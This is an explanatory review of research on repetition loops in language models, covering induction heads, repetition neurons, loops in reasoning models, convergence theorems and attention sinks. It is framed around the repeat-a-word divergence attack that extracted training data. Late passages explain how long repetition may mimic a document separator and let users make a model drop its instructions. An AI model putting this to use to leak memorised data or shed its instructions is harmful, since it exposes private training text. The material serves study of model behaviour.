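Google no longer routinely reports this test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) covers content safety, refusals and dangerous capabilities, but has no results for memorisation or divergence. It does mention that the developers removed duplicate documents from the training data, which tends to reduce memorisation.

The reports on Gemma, Google's family of open models, have changed in a similar way. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) measures memorisation, or how often a model's output matches its training data. Gemma 3 models had a much lower rate than earlier Google models, with little difference between the 4B, 12B and 27B versions, and none of the matching output contained personal information. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no such rate and says only that the developers filtered the training data, partly to reduce "the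 risk of recitation".

The newer models may still leave the task despite the missing results, and Google may still be testing them privately. The test may also have reappeared in a later model card, since Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists more than a dozen Gemini cards dated after the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Outside researchers can run the test on Gemma 4, which anyone can download, but they would need the training data or a good substitute to find out how much of the output was stored text.

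## Why does a model that has begun to repeat keep repeating?

Language models got stuck in loops long before anyone asked ChatGPT to repeat "poem". If the software always picks the most probable token, a model writing a news story often ends up repeating the same sentence. Researchers call this text degeneration.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured how often GPT-2 Large gets stuck repeating itself. They had the model continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, and counted an output as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. When they always took the most likely next token (greedy decoding), 73.66 per cent of the outputs got stuck, compared with 0.28 per cent of human-written texts.

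GPT-2 assigned a typical probability of about 67 per cent to the tokens of its own greedy output, which was dull, and about 8 per cent to the tokens of human text. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing seldom stays at high probability for long.

Random sampling prevents most of these loops. Top-p sampling, as the method proposed by Holtzman and colleagues is now usually called, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, and samples from those. With $p = 0.95$, only 0.36 per cent of outputs got stuck. But sampling is much less effective against a loop that has already started, because the probabilities have changed by then.

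### Each copy raises the probability of the next

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, call this change the self-reinforcement effect. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and fed the result to a model with 750 million parameters. They then compared the probability of the same token in successive copies, such as the first and second "oranges" in "I love oranges. I love oranges."

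A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of the tokens. The average probability rose with nearly every further copy, then levelled off. It also rose for the random strings, so a sentence does not have to make sense for repetition to reinforce it. Sentences that were probable to begin with rose faster and reached a higher probability, which helps explain why greedy output is so prone to loops, since it consists of such sentences.

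A small example with invented numbers shows what this does to entropy. Suppose that the repeated word has probability $q$ and that 1,000 other tokens share the rest equally. Then

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1000}.$$

| Copies so far | Probability of another copy | Entropy | Chance of 100 more copies at this probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 8.7 bits | practically zero |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5.0 bits | practically zero |
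| 5 | 0.9 | 1.5 bits | 0.003% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.18 bits | 37% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.02 bits | 90% |

The chance of a long run rises mostly after the first few copies, when most of the drop in entropy has already happened. Between the third and fourth rows, entropy falls by only 1.3 bits, but a long run goes from almost impossible to fairly likely.

### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism for copying is the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it. It needs help from a head in an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, explains the process with the sequence A B C A B:

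1. In an early layer, a previous-token head writes into each position which token came just before it. The hidden state of C now contains the information "preceded by B".
2. In a later layer, the induction head works on the final B. It searches for positions marked "preceded by B" and finds C.
3. The head copies C into the prediction, which raises the probability that C comes next.

The procedure is the same whatever A, B and C are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, where remembered phrases could not help predict the next token.

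In a run of "poem", every copy after the first is marked "preceded by poem" and is itself "poem", so the circuit can predict the word from the third copy onwards. A request with fifty copies already has 49 matching positions.

The softmax formula may explain why more copies would strengthen the effect. Suppose a head gives each matching position a score of 2, and the text contains 100 other tokens with a score of 0. One matching position then gets about 7 per cent of the attention, ten together get 42 per cent, and a hundred get 88 per cent. Real heads are more selective than this, but the share of attention rises steeply and then flattens out, much like the curve that Xu and colleagues measured.

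It is less certain how far induction heads account for loops in large models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, this gave them causal evidence that induction heads help a model use earlier text. For large models, most of their evidence was correlational. They also studied how models use context in general, and looping is only one case of that.

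### Repetition neurons

Attention heads are only half of each layer. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked at the other half, the blocks of artificial neurons. From each of four models with between 1.8 and 3 billion parameters, they collected 1,000 texts in which the model had fallen into a loop by itself. They averaged the activation of every neuron over the 30 tokens before the loop began and the 30 tokens after, and ranked the neurons by the difference:

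$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_n^{\text{before}} .$$

Only a few neurons had a large difference in activation, and the activation of those with the largest differences kept growing as the repetition continued. Most were in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect the repetition and those in the last layer drive the copying.

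Researchers tested whether these neurons cause loops by setting them to zero from the point where a text began to repeat. This removed up to 25 per cent of the loops, or 35 per cent with the best settings, while switching off random neurons removed fewer. When the researchers boosted the same neurons in texts without loops, loops appeared. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence, then copied sentences from before the intervention. The neurons evidently promote the copying of earlier text, not merely words that are easy to repeat.

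Boosting random neurons also produced many loops, so looping may partly be a model's response to any disturbance in its computation. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons leave about 70 per cent of the problem unexplained. These neurons also do not simply act on the output of induction heads. The two tend to occur in the same layers in Gemma-2B, but their layers do not match strongly in Pythia and LLaMA.

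Later studies looked for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that tend to have a single recognisable meaning. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used prompts much closer to the "poem" request, such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack". Layers in the middle and at the end of the model again contributed most to producing another "Jack". Strengthening certain features in those layers increased repetition, and weakening them reduced it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports features that stay near zero in normal text, jump when an endless loop begins, and remain high throughout the loop.

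### The same loop for different reasons

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether all loops work the same way inside a model. They gave Pythia 1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and let it continue greedily. It fell into a loop in 82 per cent of cases. They then removed the text before each looped passage and prompted the model with just the passage, written twice in a row. The model continued the pattern every time. This gave them pairs of identical loops, one that arose after natural text and one induced by example.

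When the loop followed natural text, the model's predictions had high probability and low entropy from the first cycle. In the induced loops, its predictions began with low confidence, and entropy fell sharply after the second cycle. The two kinds of loop converged only later.

The attention heads differed as well. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, supported both natural and induced loops, but in natural loops they peaked later, once the output itself contained two identical passages. This suggests that a loop can start for another reason and then trigger the copying mechanism. Apart from these two, many heads each contributed a little to the natural loops, while the induced loops depended on a few strong heads. In the induced loops, some other heads counteracted the repetition, and these grew in number and strength with each cycle.

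Sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. In one pair, the loop was a heading that advertised a film download. After natural text, top-p sampling with $p = 0.2$ changed the film in the heading, and with $p = 0.6$ the model moved on to ordinary prose. The induced loop did not change, even when the software sampled from the full distribution.

A request to repeat a word resembles the induced loop. The prompt supplies the pattern, nothing about the subject matter favours another "poem", and the model can continue just by copying recent text. If the comparison holds, the repetition should depend on a few copying heads and persist well under random sampling, which makes the eventual departure harder to explain. But Mahaut and Franzon's findings may not carry over, because they excluded loops of a single token and their base models had no instruction to follow. In ChatGPT, the instruction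 presumably also supported the repetition, at least at first.

### Training data or circuits?

Researchers have two explanations for why models loop at all. One puts the cause in the training data, the other in the trained network.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that the loops come from the training data. They found a strong correlation between repetition in that data and loops in the output. When they kept a model from attending to repeated words during training, it looped far less. In their view, other remedies work because they also penalise repetition in the data.

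Only about 0.02 per cent of the sentences in Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia text directly repeat the one before, but ordinary documents repeat names, phrases and bits of code all the time, and a model that can copy them predicts text better. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) that an induction head could in principle have predicted 31.7 per cent of the tokens in their training data, because the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier in the same stretch of text.

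They then trained a one-billion-parameter model with those tokens left out of the training loss, and it developed fewer and weaker induction heads. Partway through training, a normal model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for the altered model. A third model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out, scored 93.5 per cent. The altered model therefore copied poorly because the repeated pairs were left out, not because it had fewer tokens to learn from. Şahin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether such a model could still learn tasks that copying cannot solve, rather than why models loop, but their result links the two explanations by showing that repetition in the data helps build the circuits that copy.

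*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) supports this link with artificial training data. Induction heads formed reliably when pairs of tokens recurred often and the same token usually followed the first token of a pair.

The data cannot be the whole explanation, though, because models trained on the same text behave differently. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 models with a simple test, run from 96 random pairs of tokens for each model. The test finds the model's most probable next token after the pair, drops the oldest token, and repeats the step with the last two. Some runs reach a token that is its own most probable successor and repeat it forever.

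In eight of the 17 models, a large share of the starts ended at one such token. Among the models trained on The Pile, only the Pythia family did this. With Pythia 160M, 43 per cent of the starts ended at a token that repeats itself, usually the line break. With GPT-Neo 125M, which is about the same size, the figure was 5 per cent. The larger GPT-Neo models reached the line break even more often than Pythia 160M did, but then moved on. Vera Zúñiga proposes that

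$$\text{share that gets stuck} \approx \text{share that reaches the token} \times \text{whether the token continues itself},$$

where the training data seems to settle the first factor and something about the trained network the second. What that something is remains unknown, because the families differ in many details of their training.

Vera Zúñiga says that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data. The test also gives the model only two tokens of context. In four of six models, the effect disappeared once the context reached 16 tokens, so the percentages are weak evidence about how a model responds to a prompt with fifty copies of "poem".

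Different loops seem to depend on different parts of the network, which is a difficulty for the circuit explanation. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which loop on long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right, then gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. Changing one neuron stopped this model's loops on the original prompts, while the 31B model needed changes to 1,062 neurons. On new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced the number of looping outputs across four models from 46 to 12 out of 384. But the neurons that seemed most responsible varied from one loop to the next, even for the same prompt. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that they have not found a universal loop circuit.

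On this evidence, models learn to copy because of their training data, and the circuits explain how copying takes over in a given answer. Researchers can't yet use either to predict which models will loop most.

### The return of loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as chat models improved but came back with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a school mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

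All the models looped at low temperature. Temperature sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution before sampling, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 per cent of its answers, and a 32-billion version looped in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B, trained to imitate the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 per cent of its answers, while QwQ-32B looped in 4 per cent. A perfect imitation would loop no more often than the original, so Pipis and colleagues trace much of the problem to errors in learning.

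They show two ways such errors cause loops, using small models trained on an artificial path-finding task. In the first, the useful next step is hard to learn and a circular step is easy. Suppose the larger model takes the right next step in a proof 70 per cent of the time and restates a known fact 30 per cent of the time. If the smaller model cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones, it divides the 70 per cent equally among all five, giving each 14 per cent. Restating the fact, at 30 per cent, is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it repeatedly.

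In the second case, several steps are about equally good, but small errors bias the model towards one of them. The bias is similar each time the model returns to that point, so it keeps making the same choice. In both cases, self-reinforcement speeds up the loop once the text starts to repeat. A higher temperature reduced looping in these experiments, but it did not correct the errors, and the smaller models still wrote longer answers than necessary.

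*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 per cent of them and QwQ-32B on 30 per cent. Closed models looped less often. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5 per cent with reasoning switched on, and Doubao-seed-1.6 on 16 per cent. These problems were deliberately difficult, and on a set of ordinary contest problems no model looped more than 10 per cent of the time.

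Loops of digits occurred in models of every type, but loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. Statement loops tended to begin when the model could not solve the problem and kept starting new attempts with words like "But" and "Wait". The attempts repeated the same ideas before they repeated the same wording. Once the wording repeated, the entropy fell towards zero. Duan and colleagues found that attention then went mostly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens, which were all repetition and so reinforced the loop.

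Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and how often it loops, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their own figures vary by model family. The rate falls from 62 per cent at 7B to 56 at 14B and 50 at 32B in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen series, but stays near 30 per cent at all three sizes tested in the Qwen3 series. Larger size probably reduces looping in some families, but how a model was trained can matter more.

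### When does a loop become permanent?

Starting a loop and staying in one are separate problems, and whether a loop starts can depend on as few as two tokens. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found the point where a loop began in a Llama model's output, replaced two tokens there with other likely candidates, and let the model continue. The share of looping outputs fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent under greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent under top-p sampling.

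Staying in the loop depends on how much probability the alternatives keep. If $a$ is the probability of the tokens that continue the loop and $e$ the probability of those that leave it, counting only tokens that the software is allowed to pick, then the chance of staying for one more step is

$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e} .$$

Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that top-p sampling can reduce $e$ to exactly zero. With $p = 0.9$, if "poem" has probability 0.89, the permitted tokens must include at least one other, so the repetition can end at any step. At 0.91, "poem" is the only permitted token. Without the cut-off, a word with a steady probability of 0.91 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being repeated another 50 times. With it, the word repeats for as long as its probability stays at 0.9 or above, unless the software also applies a repetition penalty.

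Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short structured passages up to 200 times in eleven models. Between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages were locked in this way throughout the last ten repetitions under top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$, compared with none under sampling from the full distribution.

A random draw of a different token can therefore end a run of "poem" only if the software still permits other tokens. In a locked loop, the probability of "poem" has to fall first, and the self-reinforcement effect would not lower it. The curves that Xu and colleagues and Chen and Wang measured rise or level off, but they stop at 100 and 200 repetitions and mostly concern whole sentences. For a single repeated token, the probability of another copy can collapse after about 250 repetitions.

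## Why does a long repetition of one token break off?

The simplest explanation is chance. Under random sampling, the model has a small probability of choosing a different token at each step, so a long run is likely to break. If it repeats the token with probability 0.99 at each step, half of all runs end within 69 steps and 8 per cent last for 250.

If chance alone ended the repetition, a run of 500 copies would be no more likely to end at the next step than a run of five. Runs of a two-token word would also tend to end after fewer copies than runs of a one-token word, other things being equal, because each copy requires sampling two tokens.

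In a 2023 paper, Nasr and colleagues took 40 words and measured how likely gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was to produce another copy of each after a given number of copies. They used this non-chat relative of ChatGPT because OpenAI published token probabilities for it but not for the chat version. For single-token words, the typical probability fell rapidly from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent after about 250 repeats, but for words of two or three tokens it was still above 99 per cent after several thousand.

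Chance alone cannot explain this difference. The probability of another single-token copy fell from 90% to at most 0.1%, so the model will almost certainly stop repeating the token at the next step, even if the software always picks the most probable token. Chance may still decide exactly where a run ends, and it can end one early. ChatGPT often stopped after fewer than 200 copies.

Nasr and colleagues could not explain why only single-token words were unstable. Later researchers have looked for an explanation in how attention averages over the text.

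### Dilution of the instruction

The instruction can influence the next word only through attention. Since the weights add up to 1, each new copy of the word takes a little weight away from everything before it. Suppose that one attention head gives each of the $k$ instruction tokens a score of $a$, and each of the $n$ copies a score of $b$. The instruction's share of the attention is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{k\,e^{a}}{k\,e^{a} + n\,e^{b}} .$$

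The table uses invented values, with ten instruction tokens and a gap $a - b$ of 3. The last column gives the gap needed to keep the instruction's share at 80 per cent.

| Copies of the word | Instruction's share | Gap needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 3.0 |
| 250 | 45% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 6.0 |
| 4,000 | 5% | 7.4 |

The result depends heavily on the gap. With a gap of 10, the instruction would still receive 98 per cent of the attention after 4,000 copies. The number of copies needed to draw attention away from the instruction could therefore vary widely between heads, words and models.

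A head can resist dilution only while the gap keeps growing with the text, and the gap has a limit. The model computes every score from a finite vocabulary with fixed parameters, so there is a lowest possible score $m$ and a highest possible score $M$. In a text of $n$ tokens, no token's attention weight can then exceed $e^{M-m}/n$. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that every attention weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ under these conditions. In its experiment, a small model trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its attention more and more evenly across the items as the sets got larger.

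The proof applies to heads that attend to the whole text. A head that attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens avoids the spreading, but it can no longer attend directly to the instruction once the run is longer than that window.

Dilution of the instruction cannot be the whole explanation either, because longer words dilute it more. In the example, a thousand copies of a two-token word would add 2,000 tokens and leave the instruction with 9 per cent of the attention instead of 17, yet gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct continued these words almost without fail. Models can also keep repeating without an instruction, because self-reinforcement draws them into loops that nobody asked for, so a run of single tokens must lose something besides the instruction.

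### Two convergence theorems

Two theorems describe how the last token's final hidden state, and so the model's prediction, changes as the repetition gets longer. $h(\cdot)$ denotes this state for a given text.

The first comes from Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!* Take a growing text $x$ followed by a token $w$, and compare it with the same text followed by two copies of $w$. As $x$ gets longer,

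$$\left\| h(x, w) - h(x, w, w) \right\| \to 0 .$$

The theorem assumes that all token vectors are bounded and that the effect of position on attention fades to zero with distance. The proof runs as follows:

1. In the first layer, the last token of each text takes a weighted average over the tokens up to that point. The two averages differ because the extra $w$ takes some weight and moves the earlier tokens one step further away.
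2. The weight of the extra $w$ goes to zero because scores are bounded. The shift of one step stops mattering for distant tokens, which make up nearly all of a long text.
3. The layer adds the last token's own vector to the average. Both texts end in $w$, so this part is identical.
4. The next layer therefore receives nearly equal inputs and produces nearly equal outputs, and the same argument applies to each layer after it.

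Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse. A model in this condition cannot distinguish 1,000 copies of "poem" from 1,001, so it cannot count them exactly, but repeating a word forever requires no counting. The theorem does not predict that the model will leave the task. Nearly identical states produce nearly identical predictions, so a model that is very likely to continue after 1,000 copies should be about as likely to continue after 1,001.

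The second theorem identifies the state that a run approaches. Yona and colleagues consider a fixed prefix $p$ of $k$ tokens, such as an instruction, followed by $n$ copies of $w$. As $n$ grows,

$$h(p, \underbrace{w, \dots, w}_{n}) \to h(w) .$$

The model ends up in the state it would have if its entire input were one copy of the word. The proof assumes that the prefix stays the same length, the attention scores are bounded, and position affects only the queries and keys. If the model added position to the token vectors, the copies would differ and the proof would fail.

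The main step takes one line of algebra. Let $s$ be the prefix's share of attention in the first layer, $u$ the average value vector of the prefix, and $v$ the value vector of the repeated word. Every copy contributes the same $v$, so

$$\text{output} = s\,u + (1-s)\,v, \qquad \left\| \text{output} - v \right\| = s\left\| u - v \right\| \le \frac{2 r k\, e^{\delta}}{n},$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ is the largest possible gap between scores. A single copy with no prefix gives exactly $v$, because it can attend only to itself. The difference between the run and the single word therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

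Without a prefix, $s$ is zero, and a thousand copies of a token produce the same output as one, however the head divides its attention, because the average of identical vectors is that same vector. A model of this kind can detect repetition only because something different came before the repeated word, even if it was just the beginning-of-sequence token. As the prefix's share of attention shrinks, the model loses both the instruction and the evidence that the word is being repeated.

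Extending the result to later layers takes more than the argument Yona and colleagues give, which is that each layer is continuous, so nearly equal inputs give nearly equal outputs. A later layer also attends to the first few copies in the run, which the prefix still strongly influences, so a full proof must show that these copies become a negligible fraction of the total. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, prove such a step for models that use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by rotating queries and keys. They show that all copies deep inside a long run settle into nearly the same state, then extend the result one layer at a time.

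Yona and colleagues' theorem fits the end of the run better than dilution of the instruction does. A text that consists only of a single "poem" could continue in many ways, and a second "poem" is not especially likely. But the theorem doesn't predict the length at which the run should break or explain why the break is so sudden. In the example above, the instruction's share falls gradually, from 45 per cent at 250 copies to 29 per cent at 500, while the measured probability collapses. Something in the model must turn the gradual change into an abrupt one. Yona and colleagues do not address the suddenness, but they link the model's departure from the task to sink neurons, which respond to repeated tokens much as they do to a first token.

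### Tests on Gemma, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA-2

Barbero and colleagues measured the first kind of convergence in Gemma 7B, an open Google model. They asked it how many ones were in a sequence of ones, then added another one and compared the final-layer representations. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest that the computer's number format could represent. With random digits instead of ones, the difference still shrank with length, but much more slowly. In a similar test, where the model had to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

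Models often run at low precision. A common number format, bf16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. In the dilution example, the instruction's share is 0.16726 after 1,000 copies and 0.16712 after 1,001. Both round to 0.16699 in bf16, so a model that stored the share in that format would lose the difference. Developers sometimes store a model's numbers in even fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and Barbero and colleagues argue that this should make the collapse happen sooner. Repetition brings the two states close together, and low precision then makes them exactly equal at an ordinary length.

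Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5. They gave it a row of ones ending in a single zero and asked for the last digit. By the time the row was about 300 digits long, the model had begun to answer "one". It did considerably better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. They attribute this difference to the causal mask. Information from an early token can reach the end of the text through any of the tokens after it, while a late token has few such routes.

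Performance on the last digit improved when the prompt warned that the answer was not necessarily a one, and when the sequence alternated between zeros and ones. The failure therefore depends on the wording of the request as well as the length of the run, possibly because the wording changes how attention is distributed.

Gemini 1.5 did worse at counting. It had to add up a row of ones, count the ones in a row, count the ones in a mixture of ones and zeros, and count how often a word occurred in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly with the length of the input, even when the prompt asked it to work step by step. For the rows of ones, it answered "100" far more often than any other number. Barbero and colleagues suspect that it was estimating roughly instead of counting.

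These tests compare runs of different lengths or use questions about a run, so they are relevant to the first theorem. To test the second, Yona and colleagues fed LLaMA-2 a single word with nothing before it, then the same word 500 times after a beginning-of-sequence token and a short prefix. They compared the output of the first attention layer in the two cases for "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla". The difference shrank clearly as the run got longer, as the theorem predicts. This supports the one-line calculation in a real model, but it covers only the first attention layer and does not measure which word the model would produce next.

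The theorem holds for every token, but in practice some tokens do not show the effect. In LLaMA-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not make the model treat the copies like a first token. Among the four models that Yona and colleagues compared, the number of copies needed to produce the effect ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in a version of Llama 3. All these results are compatible with convergence in the limit, because the constants in the bound can differ between words and models. For the same reason, the theorem cannot be used to predict whether a particular word will cause trouble within the length that a model can handle.

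### Why do longer words survive?

Suppose that a word consists of two tokens, A and B. At each B, the attention output is an average of two different value vectors:

$$\text{output} \to c\,v_A + (1-c)\,v_B ,$$

where $c$ is the total share of the A tokens. If all scores are equal, $c$ is one half. More copies do not drive $c$ to zero, since each new B brings a new A with it. The output therefore continues to reflect the presence of A, and the text never comes to resemble a lone B.

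The copying heads need information about which token came before which. An alternating sequence provides it at every step, but when a single token repeats, only the prefix before the run does. This would explain why the model can continue "A B A B" after the instruction's influence has faded.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hidden state also converges when a prompt repeats a block of several tokens, so convergence alone does not distinguish this case from single-token repetition. They assume an unlimited context window, bounded hidden states and RoPE as the only source of information about position. The state of any fixed token after the block then approaches a limit as the number of copies grows. A repeated single token approaches the state of a word on its own, while two alternating tokens approach a state that still contains both.

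Hu and colleagues tested convergence on six open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question followed by the same answer, stated up to 1,000 times. By the loosest criterion, 87 to 100 per cent of a model's layers had converged by the end, depending on the model and the set of questions. By the strictest, 34 to 95 per cent had. Some of the models' answers changed almost immediately, others changed only after many repetitions, and some never changed. Beyond a certain point, extra copies had almost no effect. The researchers read the model's state at a fixed token after the repeated block, so they did not test whether the model would produce another copy.

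No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether different value vectors protect longer words. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) came closest in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They studied massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a hidden state and normally occur at the first token of a text. They hypothesized that these values arise when a token's attention output contains only one value vector. The first token always meets this condition, and so does a run of identical tokens, because attention has no different value vectors to mix in.

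To test this, researchers gave five models sequences of 64 tokens without a beginning-of-sequence token. When all the tokens were identical, Llama-3.2-3B had massive activations at every position. When the researchers replaced the second or third token with a different one, the massive activations remained at the positions before it and subsided afterwards. When they replaced the first token, the massive activations remained at the first position and subsided after it. Three of the five models gave consistent results across random choices of tokens. In the other two, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia 1B, the effect was weaker and depended more on the choice of tokens.

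One different token was therefore enough to change how these models processed a short run. In a longer run, that token would receive a smaller share of attention, like any other prefix, and the copies should start to look alike again. Alternating tokens, as in a repeated multi-token word, would renew the contrast with every copy. This is an inference from Kiya and colleagues' experiment, which inserted a single token, used at most 256 tokens, and did not let the models generate text.

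Barbero and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 read the last digit more reliably from an alternating sequence, and that commas kept Gemma's representations apart. They also prove that two alternating patterns of attention scores, 1 0 1 0 and 0 1 0 1, never produce the same weights, however long they get. But this proof concerns only scores, and they use it to show why their first theorem needs its assumption about position. It does not prove that a model will keep repeating a two-token word.

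A direct test would be fairly simple with an open model. Researchers could repeat one-token and two-token words several hundred times and record the hidden states and next-token probabilities. In the two-token word, they could then replace one token's value vectors with the other's. If the explanation is right, repetition of that word should become unstable.

### Can a model still tell how many copies there are?

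Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found that small models' hidden states preserved the number of repeated tokens almost perfectly even when the models gave the wrong answer. If a long run makes hidden states converge, that number should instead become harder to read from them.

He asked five chat models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families how many times "apple" appeared in a list. For ten copies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and the two larger Qwen models answered correctly. He then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a quantity from a hidden state, on lists of 3 to 15 copies. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the count at every layer after the initial token vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the figure fell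 only to 93 per cent at the final layer.

The errors arose later in the network. In the three models that miscounted, a block of neurons about 85 to 93 per cent of the way through the layers pushed the prediction towards a fixed wrong number. Disabling the block in Llama-3.2-1B changed some wrong answers but never produced the right answer for ten copies. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the block's output with an average from another task moved the answers closer to the true count. Attention did not concentrate on a few of the repeated words.

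The two studies also differ over why commas help. Barbero and colleagues found that commas keep the hidden states distinct. In Venkatesh's experiment, separating the words with commas also let Llama-3.2-3B count ten copies correctly, but he found that the late block then stopped promoting the wrong answer. Commas may help for different reasons in short and long lists.

The lengths in these experiments hardly overlap:

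| Experiment | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh, probes on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 | 3 to 15 copies | count readable |
| Barbero and colleagues, Gemma 7B | about 50 digits | one more digit makes almost no difference |
| Nasr and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | about 250 copies | probability of another copy collapses |
| Barbero and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 | about 300 digits | model misreads the last digit |
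| Yona and colleagues, LLaMA-2 | 500 copies | first-layer output approaches that of one copy |
| Hu and colleagues, six models | up to 1,000 blocks | most layers settle by the loosest criterion |

Venkatesh checked the models' answers for lists of up to 40 words, but his probes stopped at 15. At that length, the theorems easily allow a readable count. In the dilution example, the instruction would still have 93 per cent of the attention. Adding a 15th copy also lengthens the run by 7 per cent, while adding a 501st lengthens it by only 0.2 per cent.

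His probes also read the hidden state after the closing instruction to reply with an integer, not at the last "apple". Because every word in the list was the same, the probes could have measured the length of the list instead of the number of apples. Either is enough to answer the question, but we can't learn from either what information the last copy in a long run contains.

The finding refutes the common inference that a model which gives the wrong count must have lost the correct one. It weakens Gemini's counting errors as evidence for representational collapse, particularly on short sequences, because a later part of the network may have overridden a correct value. The misread digits could have the same cause. The finding does not contradict the theorems, which concern the limit of very long runs, or the measurements of hidden states in Gemma and LLaMA-2.

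Probing the last copy in runs of 250 or 500 would be a harder test of the second theorem. If the probes could still recover the exact count from the final layer, that copy's state could not yet be close to the state of a single word, and convergence would be a poor explanation for a break at that length.

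## Why does a model process repeated tokens like the start of a text?

When ChatGPT stopped repeating "poem", it wrote text that looked like part of an unrelated web page, rather than apologising, switching to another word or ending its answer. Nasr and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a long repetition has the same effect inside the model as the marker that separates documents in its training data.

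A model learns to disregard everything before such a marker, so anyone who could type one into a prompt might make the model drop its instructions. OpenAI does not let users enter the marker, but if repetition imitates it, users have a way around that restriction.

Nasr and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA 7B, which also leaves the task, although they got no training data from it. They gave the model one token repeated many times and compared each copy's query vector in the last layer with that of the beginning-of-sequence token. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity rose rapidly with the number of repeats, but did not rise in ordinary text the model had generated. Positions with similar vectors should lead to similar predictions, so after many repeats the model would predict whatever it predicts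 at the start of a document.

This similarity is suggestive, but it does not establish causation, and a query vector holds only part of the information in a hidden state. The result also seems to conflict with the convergence theorem of Yona and colleagues, under which the state of a long run approaches that of a single copy of the word, not a special marker. Both can be true if the model processes every first token in much the same way, as research on attention sinks shows most models do.

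### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a very large share of attention although it carries little information. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, puts almost 80 per cent of its attention on the beginning-of-sequence token in a typical prompt.

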